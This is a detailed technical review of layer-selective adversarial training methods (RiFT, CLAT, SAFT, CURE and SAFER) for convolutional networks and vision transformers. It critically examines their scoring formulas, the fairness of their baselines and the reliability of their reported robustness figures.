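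A model with fewer trainable weights has less capacity to memorise individual images, and Lee and Chung, among others, blame this memorisation for robust overfitting. But the model may still have plenty of capacity, since one layer of a ResNet-18 can have 590,000 weights, about 12 for every CIFAR-10 training image.

Freezing also limits drift, which is how Zhao and Bagchi explain the stability of their mostly frozen models.

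Training only some layers may also make the search easier. In full training, each layer has to adapt to inputs that keep changing as the layers before it change. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, argue that fixing early layers helps later ones adapt to adversarial images. Wang and colleagues add that most weights play little part in adversarial training. In a ViT-B, the 5% of weights with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. However, weights with tiny gradients would barely change even if trained, so freezing them may make little difference.

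### Frozen layers may hold the weakness

An attack changes the input pixels, and the effect passes through every layer. If a frozen early layer maps an attacked image of a cat and an ordinary image of a dog to the same features, no amount of training in later layers can separate them.

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that on CIFAR-10, vulnerability to adversarial attacks lies mainly in the early layers. Adversarial training of those layers improved robustness. Retraining only the first two modules of a robust network on clean images undid its robustness and had little effect on clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the later modules of a ResNet-50 mattered more. A rule such as "freeze the early layers" could therefore work on one dataset and fail on another.

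Other experiments support training the later layers. Gowda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean images, reset some of its four blocks, and trained only those blocks adversarially. Training the early blocks reduced robust overfitting but gave poor accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Training later blocks lowered accuracy less, and training the two middle blocks together gave fairly stable robust accuracy. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) tested the effect of "forgetting" the weights in different layers during training. Forgetting early layers often lowered robust test accuracy, while forgetting the last two reduced the gap between training and test robustness. The paper attributes this to early layers learning general features and later layers having more capacity to memorise. If so, the layers that are best at learning new images are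 also the most likely to overfit.

Some evidence on transformers counts against freezing. *Elytra* (2025) compared ViT and Swin models after adversarial fine-tuning and found that those with fewer frozen parameters did better on adversarial data. Choosing the layers more carefully might have given better results. RiFT and CLAT both try to do this, each using a different measurement.

### RiFT: training the least critical layer

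*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proposed RiFT to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. RiFT looks for a layer that can change without making the model less robust, then retrains that layer on clean images.

The method scores each layer by its module robust criticality, or MRC. This is the largest rise in adversarial loss when only that layer's weights change, by up to a tenth of their length:

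$$\text{MRC}_i = \max_{\|v_i\|_2 \le 0.1\|\theta_i\|_2} R(\theta + v_i) - R(\theta)$$

MRC is the sharpness of the adversarial loss when only one layer's weights change, with the change limited relative to the layer's size, as in AWP. It can vary greatly between layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to another layer raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, nearly all of it.

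RiFT then works as follows.

1. Choose the layer with the lowest MRC and freeze all the others.
2. Fine-tune that layer on clean images for ten epochs.
3. Mix the old and new weights, $\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\theta_{\text{new}}$, and choose the $\alpha$ that most improves clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

Zhu and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a layer within the limit can't raise the adversarial loss by more than the layer's MRC, which follows from the definition of MRC as the largest rise that any such change can cause. In practice, they only estimate this maximum, using adversarial images that they compute once and keep fixed, and they don't hold the fine-tuned weights within the limit. They therefore rely on the third step, which checks robust accuracy, as the safeguard.

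The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Layers fine-tuned on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (PGD-AT) | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least critical | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Two least critical | 83.41% | 52.47% |
| Most critical | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| All | 83.56% | 52.66% |

Clean accuracy rose by about two points whichever layers Zhu and colleagues trained. Training the least critical layer preserved about one point more robust accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when they also trained the second least critical layer. They point out that MRC tests one layer at a time, so it can't predict what happens when two layers change together.

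The comparison may also favour RiFT, because the four alternatives were probably run without the third step. That step is supposed to keep robust accuracy from ending more than 0.1 points below its original value, and all four ended further below than that. With the step, they might have kept more of their robustness.

Across three networks and three datasets, RiFT improved clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5 points and changed robust accuracy by at most 0.1. RiFT therefore does not remedy robust overfitting. *Lorica* (2025) used a similar step to personalise robust models, adding a small network that selects which layers to train on clean data.

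### CLAT: finding the layers that amplify an attack

CLAT, short for criticality-leveraged adversarial training, comes from the same lead researchers as SAFER. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, measure how much an attack on the image disturbs the features inside the network. If $F_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$ and has $N_i$ numbers, the layer's feature weakness is

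$$W_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)\|_2\right].$$

A high weakness doesn't mean that layer $i$ is at fault, because the disturbance may have built up in earlier layers. CLAT therefore divides by the weakness of the layer before:

$$C_i = \frac{W_i}{W_{i-1}}, \qquad C_1 = W_1.$$

This is the criticality index. Suppose a network has four layers with weaknesses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0.

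| Layer | Weakness | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 |

The attack disturbs layer 4's output the most, but nearly all of that disturbance was already there after layer 3. CLAT would train layer 3 first because that layer tripled the disturbance. The product of the four indices is 1.0, which is the weakness of the final layer.

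Finding the worst attack for every layer would be slow, so CLAT runs one ordinary PGD attack against the model's final output and compares the features of the clean and attacked images at each layer. Ten training images give almost the same layer ranking as 100.

The index has some weaknesses. The first layer's value isn't a ratio, so it isn't really comparable with the others. The index also depends on scale, as plain sharpness does. In a ReLU network, multiplying the output of layer 2 by ten and dividing the weights of layer 3 by ten would leave every prediction the same, but layer 2's index would rise from 1.5 to 15 and layer 3's would fall from 3.0 to 0.3, so CLAT would choose a different layer. Dividing by $N_i$ adds another distortion, because the straight-line distance grows only with the square root of the number of features. If a layer outputs half as many features as it receives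 and the attack changes every feature by the same amount, the index is 1.41 instead of 1.

CLAT trains the chosen layers, $S$, with a loss in two parts:

$$\min_{\theta_S} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \sum_{i \in S} \|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)\|_2\right]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second penalises changes in the chosen layers' features under attack, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the first part, a layer could reduce the penalty to zero by producing the same features for every image. The attack in this phase is designed to change the features, whereas the one in PGD-AT is designed to raise the classification loss.

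In the main experiments, Gopal and colleagues train all the layers with PGD-AT for 50 epochs, then use CLAT for another 50. They choose about 5% of the layers, or five in a DenseNet-121 and one in a ResNet-18. Training makes these layers less critical, so CLAT recalculates the index and selects layers again every ten epochs.

RiFT trains the least critical layers and CLAT trains the most critical, but they don't contradict each other. In RiFT, a layer is critical if its weights can't change much without raising the adversarial loss, so RiFT avoids training these layers to protect robustness while it improves clean accuracy. In CLAT, a layer is critical if it amplifies a change to the image, and training these layers is meant to improve robustness. SAFER scores layers by their sensitivity to weight changes, as RiFT does, but trains those with the highest scores, as CLAT does.

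### CLAT's results on convolutional networks

CLAT improved AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 to 3.3 points across six convolutional networks. It also raised clean accuracy, for example from 80.05% to 81.03% for DenseNet-121. The table compares AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different choices of layers. "Fixed" means CLAT chose the critical layers once and never updated the choice.

| Network | PGD-AT | Most critical | Least critical | Random | Fixed |
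|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 47.56% | 49.91% | 48.81% | 39.81% | 47.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.22% | 49.45% | 47.10% | 40.29% | 46.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 40.48% | 42.86% | 40.91% | 33.50% | not given |

Training only randomly chosen layers did much worse than ordinary adversarial training, so having few trainable weights isn't enough by itself. Gopal and colleagues take this as evidence that the criticality index finds the right layers.

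But training the least critical layers also beat PGD-AT. For DenseNet-121, it gained 1.25 points, compared with 2.35 for CLAT, so more than half of CLAT's gain did not depend on choosing the layers that the index recommends. That part may have come from the new loss or from training fewer layers.

The results for random layers are also hard to explain. On DenseNet-121, their accuracy was nine points below the worse of the most and least critical sets, although a random selection should contain layers of high, medium and low criticality and so score between the two. Gopal and colleagues chose the best number of layers separately for the most and least critical sets, but may not have done the same for the random set. The least critical set is therefore the better comparison, and it suggests that the index adds one to two and a half points.

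Updating the selection seems to matter about as much. With fixed layers, CLAT did slightly worse than PGD-AT on both networks. The ranking changes quickly during training. Only two of the five most critical layers in DenseNet-121 at epoch 70 were still in the top five at epoch 90.

There is also some direct evidence that CLAT reduces robust overfitting. When Gopal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 for 150 epochs, robust accuracy with PGD-AT levelled off around epochs 80 to 100 and then declined considerably, but with CLAT it did not decline.

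The comparisons with other methods are less reliable. Gopal and colleagues' PGD-AT figures for ResNet-18 under PGD match those in the RiFT paper to two decimal places, so they probably came from Zhu and colleagues' model. In the same row, accuracy falls from 53.63% under PGD to 40.48% under AutoAttack, an unusually large drop. For a very similar network, Gowda and colleagues report that PGD-AT scores 48.21% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 42.46% at its last. CLAT's score of 42.86% is therefore little better than that of a network that has already overfitted. Gopal and colleagues report the lowest of at least ten runs, which may explain part of the difference.

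One comparison with RiFT is wrong. Gopal and colleagues list RiFT's clean accuracy for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 as 62.35%, just below CLAT's 62.38%. But Zhu and colleagues report 62.35% as the accuracy before RiFT and 64.56% after it.

CLAT also appeared to improve on AWP alone when the two were combined. The combination is the closest test of SAFER's general idea on a convolutional network. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.39% with AWP and 58.41% with both methods. But the AWP figure matches the one Wu, Xia and Wang published for 20-step PGD, while Gopal and colleagues describe their test as ten-step PGD. The combined method may therefore have faced a weaker attack, which could account for some of the three-point gain.

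All of this evidence is from convolutional networks. Gopal and colleagues warn that their measure of weakness may be imprecise for vision transformers, which mix several types of layer.

### Choosing individual weights

A layer may contain both useful and harmful weights, so some methods select individual weights instead. Wang and colleagues' method, SAFT, runs one epoch of adversarial training on a pre-trained transformer and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then trains the roughly 5% of weights with the largest totals and freezes the rest. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the same number of weights in a ViT-B on CIFAR-10.

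| Weights trained | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.04% | 43.60% |
| Largest gradients on adversarial images | 82.55% | 44.41% |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33% | 25.36% |
| Largest weights | 38.32% | 22.18% |
| Random | 52.32% | 11.92% |

The choice of weights again makes a large difference, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Every version used the same learning rate and trained for 40 epochs. The optimiser moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the weights with the largest gradients train the fastest. The randomly chosen weights might have done better with a higher learning rate or more epochs.

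Wang and colleagues suggest that SAFT beats full training on ViT-B because it reduces robust overfitting. However, they kept the learning rate high until epoch 35, which left little time for the usual decline in robust accuracy. SAFT also had lower AutoAttack accuracy than full training on two other transformers, with 38.47% against 40.53% on ViT-S and 33.20% against 35.92% on Swin-B.

SAFT never updates its selection, even though the weights with the largest gradients change during training. After ten epochs, only 56% of the original selection would still have qualified. SAFT's good result on ViT-B suggests that frequent re-selection isn't always necessary, contrary to what CLAT's results imply. Freezing the other weights lowered peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB but barely changed the time per training step, which went from 1.12 to 1.11 seconds.

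Gowda and colleagues' method, CURE, continually chooses which weights to train. It scores each weight by a weighted average of its gradients on clean and adversarial images, and updates only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. With a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 50.23% at both the best and last checkpoints, so there was no robust overfitting. With a larger network, CURE's accuracy also did not decline, but it reached only 52.10%, compared with 53.42% for plain PGD-AT with early stopping. CURE also trains the model to agree with a running average of its own past weights, which may account for some of its stability.

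### Which parts of a vision transformer should change?

Li and colleagues compared seven ways to fine-tune a ViT-B. They trained on clean images, without adversarial training, and tested robustness only under a mild PGD attack.

For each method, they recorded clean and robust accuracy throughout fine-tuning and kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both. They then calculated the area under the curve through these points. A larger area means a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. The table shows five of the seven methods. BitFit trains only the bias terms, and Compacter adds small, compressed layers to each block.

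| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA in the attention layers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Final layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training the bias terms works best for simple datasets, and that harder datasets call for changes in or around the attention layers. The second conclusion is weak. BitFit, which trains the bias terms, was the best or nearly the best method on every dataset. Compacter beat it by only 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets, and LoRA in the attention layers did worse than full fine-tuning on Caltech-256.

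They also use a simple linear classifier to argue that updating more weights makes a model rely on more fragile features. Their calculation mistakenly counts each feature's noise twice, as if the two copies were independent. In their example, full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which can't change any prediction, yet their formula gives a different accuracy.

Zhao and Bagchi's adversarial fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to SAFER, and its results also favoured keeping most of the original weights fixed. But neither experiment tested whether a few complete layers, chosen by their sensitivity, are the best ones to train.

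## How does SAFER combine layer selection with sharpness-aware minimisation?

SAFER first trains the whole transformer adversarially. It then picks the few layers where a small change to the weights would raise the adversarial loss the most, trains only those layers with SAM, and reselects them every ten epochs. This takes about 3% longer than ordinary adversarial training. The scores used to pick layers take little compute, but they measure gradients rather than curvature, and a layer with a high score isn't necessarily overfitting.

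### The layer score

CLAT, which scores a layer by how much it amplifies an attack on the image, works poorly on transformers. *Optimizing Deep Neural Networks* (Gopal, 2025) suggests that this is because self-attention spreads a disturbance through the network differently from convolutions. Gopal and colleagues add that the outputs of attention, projection and MLP layers are too different for changes in them to be comparable. SAFER instead compares changes in the loss, which has the same units whichever layer changes.

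Let $L_{\text{adv}}(w, x)$ be the loss on image $x$ under the strongest permitted attack. The sharpness of layer $i$ is the most this loss can rise when only that layer's weights, $w_i$, move by up to $\rho$, added up over a batch $B$:

$$\gamma_i = \sum_{x \in B} \left[\max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{adv}}(w_i + v, x) - L_{\text{adv}}(w_i, x)\right]$$

This measure is similar to RiFT's, but RiFT limits each layer's weight perturbation to a fraction of the norm of that layer's weights, whereas SAFER uses the same $\rho$ for every layer.

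Finding the maximum for every layer would be slow, so Gopal and colleagues approximate the loss with a straight line, as SAM does. If $g_i(x)$ is the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to layer $i$'s weights, the worst change of length $\rho$ points along it and raises the loss by about $\rho\|g_i(x)\|_2$. The sharpness is therefore roughly

$$\gamma_i \approx \rho \sum_{x \in B} \|g_i(x)\|_2.$$

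Since $\rho$ is the same for every layer, it doesn't affect the ranking, and the score is simply the sum of the gradient lengths.

For example, suppose two layers have two weights each, and their gradients on a single image are (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8). The gradients have lengths 5 and 1 and point in the same direction, so with $\rho = 0.05$ the worst change to either layer is (0.03, 0.04). This raises the loss by $3 \times 0.03 + 4 \times 0.04 = 0.25$ in the first layer and by 0.05 in the second, so SAFER would train the first layer.

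Other researchers had already ranked layers by gradient norm. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) describes a version of SAM that perturbs only the layers with the largest gradients and reselects them after every update. SAFER applies this idea to the adversarial loss and also freezes the remaining layers.

### The training procedure

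The full method has five steps.

1. Train all the layers. Gopal and colleagues usually begin with fewer than ten epochs on clean images, followed by 50 epochs of PGD-AT.
2. Score the layers. Take a batch of training images, attack them with PGD-20, and use one backward pass to compute the gradient for every layer.
3. Select the 5% or so with the highest scores, which is two of 36 in DeiT-Tiny, and freeze the rest.
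4. Train the selected layers with SAM for ten epochs, making new adversarial images for each batch.
5. Return to step 2.

Fine-tuning starts with a learning rate of 0.015. It lasted 20 epochs in Gopal and colleagues' comparison of fixed and updated selections. That is long enough for two selections, so at most four of DeiT-Tiny's 36 layers would change after the initial phase.

Gopal and colleagues don't report their value of $\rho$, which affects the SAM updates but not the layer ranking. Their formula covers only one selected layer, so it is unclear whether two layers share a single $\rho$ or get one each. If the layers' gradients had lengths of 5 and 1, a shared $\rho$ of 0.05 would move the layers by about 0.049 and 0.010, while a separate $\rho$ of 0.05 for each would move both by 0.05.

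Ordinary SAM uses the shared version. The analysis of SAM in *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Huang, Deng and Pang, 2026) implies that full SAM would already move the layers SAFER selects further than any others. The bigger difference between SAFER and full SAM is that SAFER stops updating everything else.

### Which layers does it select?

DeiT-Tiny has 12 blocks and uses vectors with 192 entries, according to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. Each block presumably contains three of the 36 layers: the query, key and value matrices together, the output projection, and the MLP. These would have about 111,000, 37,000 and 295,000 weights respectively. Two layers could then contain from about 1% to 10% of the model's weights.

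In DeiT-Tiny, layers 11 and 10 scored highest, followed by 13, 8 and 16. If the layers are numbered in network order, the top two are both in the fourth block. In ViT-S, the top five layers were more spread out (5, 9, 14, 20 and 25). By contrast, *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method* found unusually large gradients in some layers near the output of two convolutional networks.

The ranking barely depends on the images. DeiT-Tiny's top two layers were the same on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, and the same for batches of 50 images as for batches of 500. Gopal and colleagues also repeated the scoring more than 1,000 times per network with randomly chosen images and got consistent rankings. (They describe 50 images as 0.001% of the training data, but for CIFAR-10 it is 0.1%.)

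They suggest that something about the structure of these layers makes them prone to overfitting, and leave the explanation to future work. The consistency shows that the ranking isn't due to the particular images they sampled. But a flawed measure can also be consistent, so consistency doesn't establish whether the measure identifies the right layers.

### Reusing the adversarial images

Once SAM has moved the weights uphill, the strongest attack on each image may have changed. Strictly, SAFER should run PGD again at the new weights, because its objective is

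$$\min_{w_S} \sum_{x} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w_S + v,\; x + \delta),$$

where $w_S$ stands for the selected weights and $v$ for SAM's uphill step. Gopal and colleagues instead reuse the adversarial images they made for the original weights. They argue that the weight change is small, so the strongest attack should be nearly the same.

For a linear classifier with the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.58$, the score falls fastest when the attacker lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. Changing the weights from (3, −2) to (3.03, −1.96) doesn't change their signs, so the same attack is still the strongest. In a deep network, even a small change in the weights may change which attack is strongest. The loss on the reused images can equal but not exceed the worst loss at the new weights, so the model may train against a slightly weaker attack than the objective requires.

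The shortcut is probably harmless, since AWP uses it too and works well on convolutional networks, but Gopal and colleagues don't test its effect on transformers.

It also saves a lot of time. Running PGD again would raise the number of backward passes per update from 22 to 42.

For DeiT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, an epoch of PGD-AT took about 290 seconds and an epoch of SAFER took 298, an increase of 2.8%. SAM adds one pass to PGD-AT's 21 passes, which would increase the time by 4.8% if every pass took equally long, but the passes that update the weights are probably faster in SAFER because they need gradients for only two layers. Scoring the layers took another 7.2 seconds every ten epochs.

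### A gradient is not a curvature

Gopal and colleagues describe their score as an analysis of the loss's curvature, but the straight-line approximation removes the curvature. Huang and colleagues keep it in their analysis of SAM. For a single layer that moves a distance $\rho$ along its gradient $g$, their formula becomes

$$\text{rise in loss} \approx \rho\|g\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 h,$$

where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. SAFER's score includes only the first term.

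Suppose one layer has a gradient of length 1 and no curvature, and another has a gradient of length 0.5 and a curvature of 100. With $\rho = 0.05$, the loss rises by 0.05 in the first layer and by $0.025 + 0.125 = 0.15$ in the second. SAFER would choose the first layer because its gradient is larger, although the second is three times as sharp. At a minimum, the gradient is zero, so the score would be zero however sharp the minimum was.

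This may matter more late in training, when SAFER scores the layers. Foret and colleagues found that a single gradient step estimated the worst nearby loss well for most of training but less well near convergence. However, they trained their networks on clean images. Adversarial loss usually stays higher, so a model may still have large gradients after 50 epochs.

Gopal and colleagues present the approximation as a way to save computation, but they don't compare its ranking with one based on the full maximum. With ten uphill steps for each of 36 layers, the comparison would take 360 passes over a batch of 50 images, less than 2% of the work in one epoch of PGD-AT on CIFAR-10.

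### Individual gradients can cancel out

SAFER's formula sums the lengths of the individual images' gradients. An ordinary backward pass sums the gradients themselves, and the length of that sum can be much smaller. The table shows how this difference could change which layer SAFER selects.

| | Gradient on image 1 | Gradient on image 2 | Sum of the lengths | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
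| Layer A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Layer B | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The formula would select layer A, while an ordinary backward pass would select layer B. Software can compute each image's gradient separately, but Gopal and colleagues mention only a "single backward pass" and don't discuss the difference.

The sum of the lengths estimates how much the loss could rise if each image had its own worst weight change, while the length of the sum estimates the rise if the whole batch shared one change, as it does in SAM training.

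Huang and colleagues show how the two are related. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient over $m$ independently drawn images, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar g\|^2 = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\|g(x)\|^2 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\|\mathbb{E}\,g(x)\|^2.$$

Suppose individual gradients typically have length 10 but largely cancel out, so their true average has length 1. For a batch of 50, the right-hand side is $2 + 0.98$, so about two thirds of the result comes from variation between images and one third from their shared direction. As the shared part shrinks late in training, the two kinds of score should become more alike.

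The version with individual gradients is probably the better measure of overfitting. Foret and colleagues found that sharpness predicted the gap between training and test performance better when they calculated it over smaller groups of images. If robust overfitting comes from memorising individual images, as Lee and Chung argue, the gradients of those images may also point in different directions, which an ordinary backward pass could miss.

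Individual gradients also provide some information about curvature. Their average squared size equals the average curvature under standard assumptions, including that the model's predicted probabilities are correct. Huang and colleagues therefore use squared gradients as a substitute for curvature that takes less computation, but warn that the two aren't equal in general.

### Large layers and rescaled layers

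Gopal and colleagues' score does not adjust for layer size, although they call it a unified measure for layers of different types and sizes. A layer with 10,000 weights, each with a gradient of 0.01, scores $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1$. A layer with 100 weights, each with a gradient of 0.05, scores only 0.5, although each of its weights is five times as sensitive.

One reason to leave the score unadjusted is that the larger layer in this example can raise the loss more if every layer may move the same distance. Huang and colleagues chose not to divide by size in their method because they wanted to measure the total sensitivity of each part of the network.

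Layer size doesn't seem to determine the choice in DeiT-Tiny either. An MLP has eight times as many weights as an output projection, so it would score 2.8 times as high if all the weights had equal gradients. But if the 36 layers are three per block, in the order given above, one of the top two is an output projection, the smallest type, whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1.

More seriously, the score, like plain sharpness, depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying an attention layer's value matrix and its bias by ten, and dividing the output projection's matrix by ten, leaves every prediction the same but makes the value matrix's gradient ten times smaller and the projection's ten times larger. Gradient lengths of 5 and 1 would become 0.5 and 10, so SAFER could choose a different layer even though the model's predictions hadn't changed. Multiplying each gradient's length by the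 length of the corresponding weights would prevent this. Gopal and colleagues don't discuss the issue.

### Are the sharpest layers the ones that overfit?

Gopal and colleagues justify the score with the SAM bound, which limits how much higher the loss can be on new images than on training images. The limit rises with sharpness, so they conclude that sharper layers are more prone to overfitting. The bound can cover attacked images, because the worst-case loss on an image is still a loss, but it doesn't support the conclusion about individual layers.

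An upper limit on the gap doesn't determine its actual size. Two models with limits of 0.25 and 0.05 could have gaps of 0.02 and 0.04, so the model with the lower limit could be overfitting more.

The bound also applies to all the weights together. Treating the frozen layers as a fixed part of the model doesn't make it valid for one layer, because the proof compares the trained weights with a distribution that must not depend on the training images. SAFER's frozen layers have already been trained on those images for 50 epochs, and they may contain memorised details, which freezing would preserve.

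A more direct test would be to train one layer at a time and check whether the highest-scoring layers produce the largest gaps between training and test robustness. Gopal and colleagues do not report such a test, and they leave open why some layers become prone to overfitting and how to identify them more precisely.

A large gradient could also mean that a layer still has a lot to learn. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a sign of both sharpness and importance for further training. SAFER's score can't separate the two, so training the selected layers might improve robustness even if they weren't the ones overfitting.

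Cheng and colleagues also criticise SAFER for always choosing the layers with the largest gradients, since a layer whose gradient is temporarily small may never get trained. When they fine-tuned DeiT-Small on clean images with a similar rule, choosing the top layers again at every step, training failed to converge after the first epoch. By their count, 137 of the 200 layers were never active during that epoch. Their own method chooses layers at random but favours those with larger gradients. It reached 98.12% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.22% for SAM on all layers.

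This failure is weak evidence against SAFER, which trains every layer for 50 epochs before it freezes any, so even the layers it never selects have had time to learn the task. The failure is a better argument against skipping that initial phase, and Gopal and colleagues found that SAFER converged much more slowly without it.

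## How much robustness does SAFER add, and can its figures be trusted?

On CIFAR-10, SAFER made DeiT-Tiny 14 points more robust than full-model SAM did under PGD-20, the attack it trained on, but only 5 points more robust under AutoAttack. The smaller gain is more believable because PGD-20 missed many adversarial examples that other attacks found. Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile with one another.

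### The tests and the baselines

Gopal and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.03, or 7.65/255, which is slightly less than the usual 8/255. Judging by how accuracy falls at larger limits, the smaller limit raises accuracy by about half a percentage point.

The models were trained and tested against PGD-20 with the same settings, so a high score could reflect either general robustness or resistance to that particular attack. AutoAttack helps distinguish between the two because no model was trained on it.

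The SAFER paper reports the lowest accuracy from at least ten runs of each experiment. This is cautious, but the paper gives no averages or spread, so we can't tell how much results varied between runs. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about half a percentage point.

The three main baselines are PGD-AT with ordinary SGD, PGD-AT with SAM on every layer, and ARD combined with PRM. Several of the figures for SGD and for ARD with PRM, including both AutoAttack figures for ViT-B, are identical to those Mo and colleagues published. They probably come from that earlier paper, in which case they may not be the lowest of ten runs.

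The SAM baseline is more useful because it separates the benefit of choosing layers from the benefit of SAM. It is also an imperfect match, since SAFER normally begins with a few epochs on clean images, while models trained only with PGD-AT had no such epochs.

### Results for DeiT-Tiny

The last column shows how many points higher the PGD-20 score is than the AutoAttack score.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
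|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, SGD | 75.46% | 48.10% | 43.62% | 4.48 |
| All layers, SAM | 77.12% | 54.45% | 45.12% | 9.33 |
| SAFER with random layers | 79.15% | 65.46% | 45.38% | 20.08 |
| SAFER with fixed layers | 80.10% | 64.49% | 47.53% | 16.96 |
| SAFER | 82.36% | 68.50% | 50.12% | 18.38 |

SAFER also improved clean accuracy by 5.24 points over full-model SAM. Gopal and colleagues describe gains of typically around 5% and up to 20%. For DeiT-Tiny, the gain over the SGD baseline is 20.4 points under PGD-20 but only 6.5 under AutoAttack.

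The version with randomly chosen layers achieved 11.01 points of SAFER's 14.05-point gain over full-model SAM under PGD-20, but only 0.26 points of its 5.00-point gain under AutoAttack. On ViT-S, random layers raised PGD-20 accuracy from 52.10% to 64.35%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.11% to 46.19%. Training a few layers with SAM seems to raise PGD-20 accuracy whether or not the model becomes more robust.

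The comparison with random layers is also the best evidence for SAFER's way of choosing layers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was higher with the selected layers than with random ones, by 4.74 points on DeiT-Tiny and 3.93 on ViT-S. The clean phase at the start probably doesn't explain the difference, because the random-layer models presumably had it too. The comparison shows that the selected layers were better ones to train, but not that they were the ones overfitting.

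When SAFER kept its first selection of layers instead of choosing again every ten epochs, DeiT-Tiny's accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.59 points lower, a loss of about half of SAFER's gain over full-model SAM. Gopal and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs in this experiment, so the two versions should have been the same for the first ten. The whole difference therefore comes from a single reselection affecting a couple of layers, which makes it surprisingly large. They report that the gap widens with longer fine-tuning but give no figures.

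Accuracy also depends on how many layers are trained. DeiT-Tiny and ViT-S both did best when two of their 36 layers were trained, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette. Accuracy fell as more layers were trained, and it fell faster for ViT-S, whose layers are larger. Gopal and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of optimising many weights under SAM. They don't mention a separate validation set, so they may have chosen the number of layers by test accuracy, which would slightly inflate SAFER's results.

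### Does SAFER prevent the late decline?

Gopal and colleagues extended training to 150 epochs to see whether SAFER makes early stopping unnecessary. This is a reasonable test because the learning rate fell gradually to zero, and robust overfitting usually appears once the rate is low. Clean and robust accuracy both declined as training continued with PGD-AT and SAM, but both kept improving when SAFER was used from epoch 50.

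This is the most direct evidence that SAFER reduces robust overfitting. However, the robustness curves almost certainly show accuracy under PGD, because their scale runs up to 70% while SAFER's AutoAttack accuracy is only about 50%. A model that was gradually learning to resist only PGD would produce the same rising curve. Gopal and colleagues also don't say whether their main SAM figures come from the best checkpoint or the last. If they come from the last, early stopping might provide some of the same advantage as SAFER.

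The researchers also tried SAFER from the first epoch, with no initial phase on all layers. In a 70-epoch comparison, it converged much more slowly but eventually did about as well as PGD-AT. With two layers selected every ten epochs, at most 14 of the 36 layers would have been trained. Such a result would be remarkable from random weights, so the model was probably pre-trained, as in the work by Mo and colleagues whose settings the researchers followed.

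### What is gradient masking?

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients don't lead an attack to the adversarial examples that exist. PGD then misses them, so the model looks more robust than it is.

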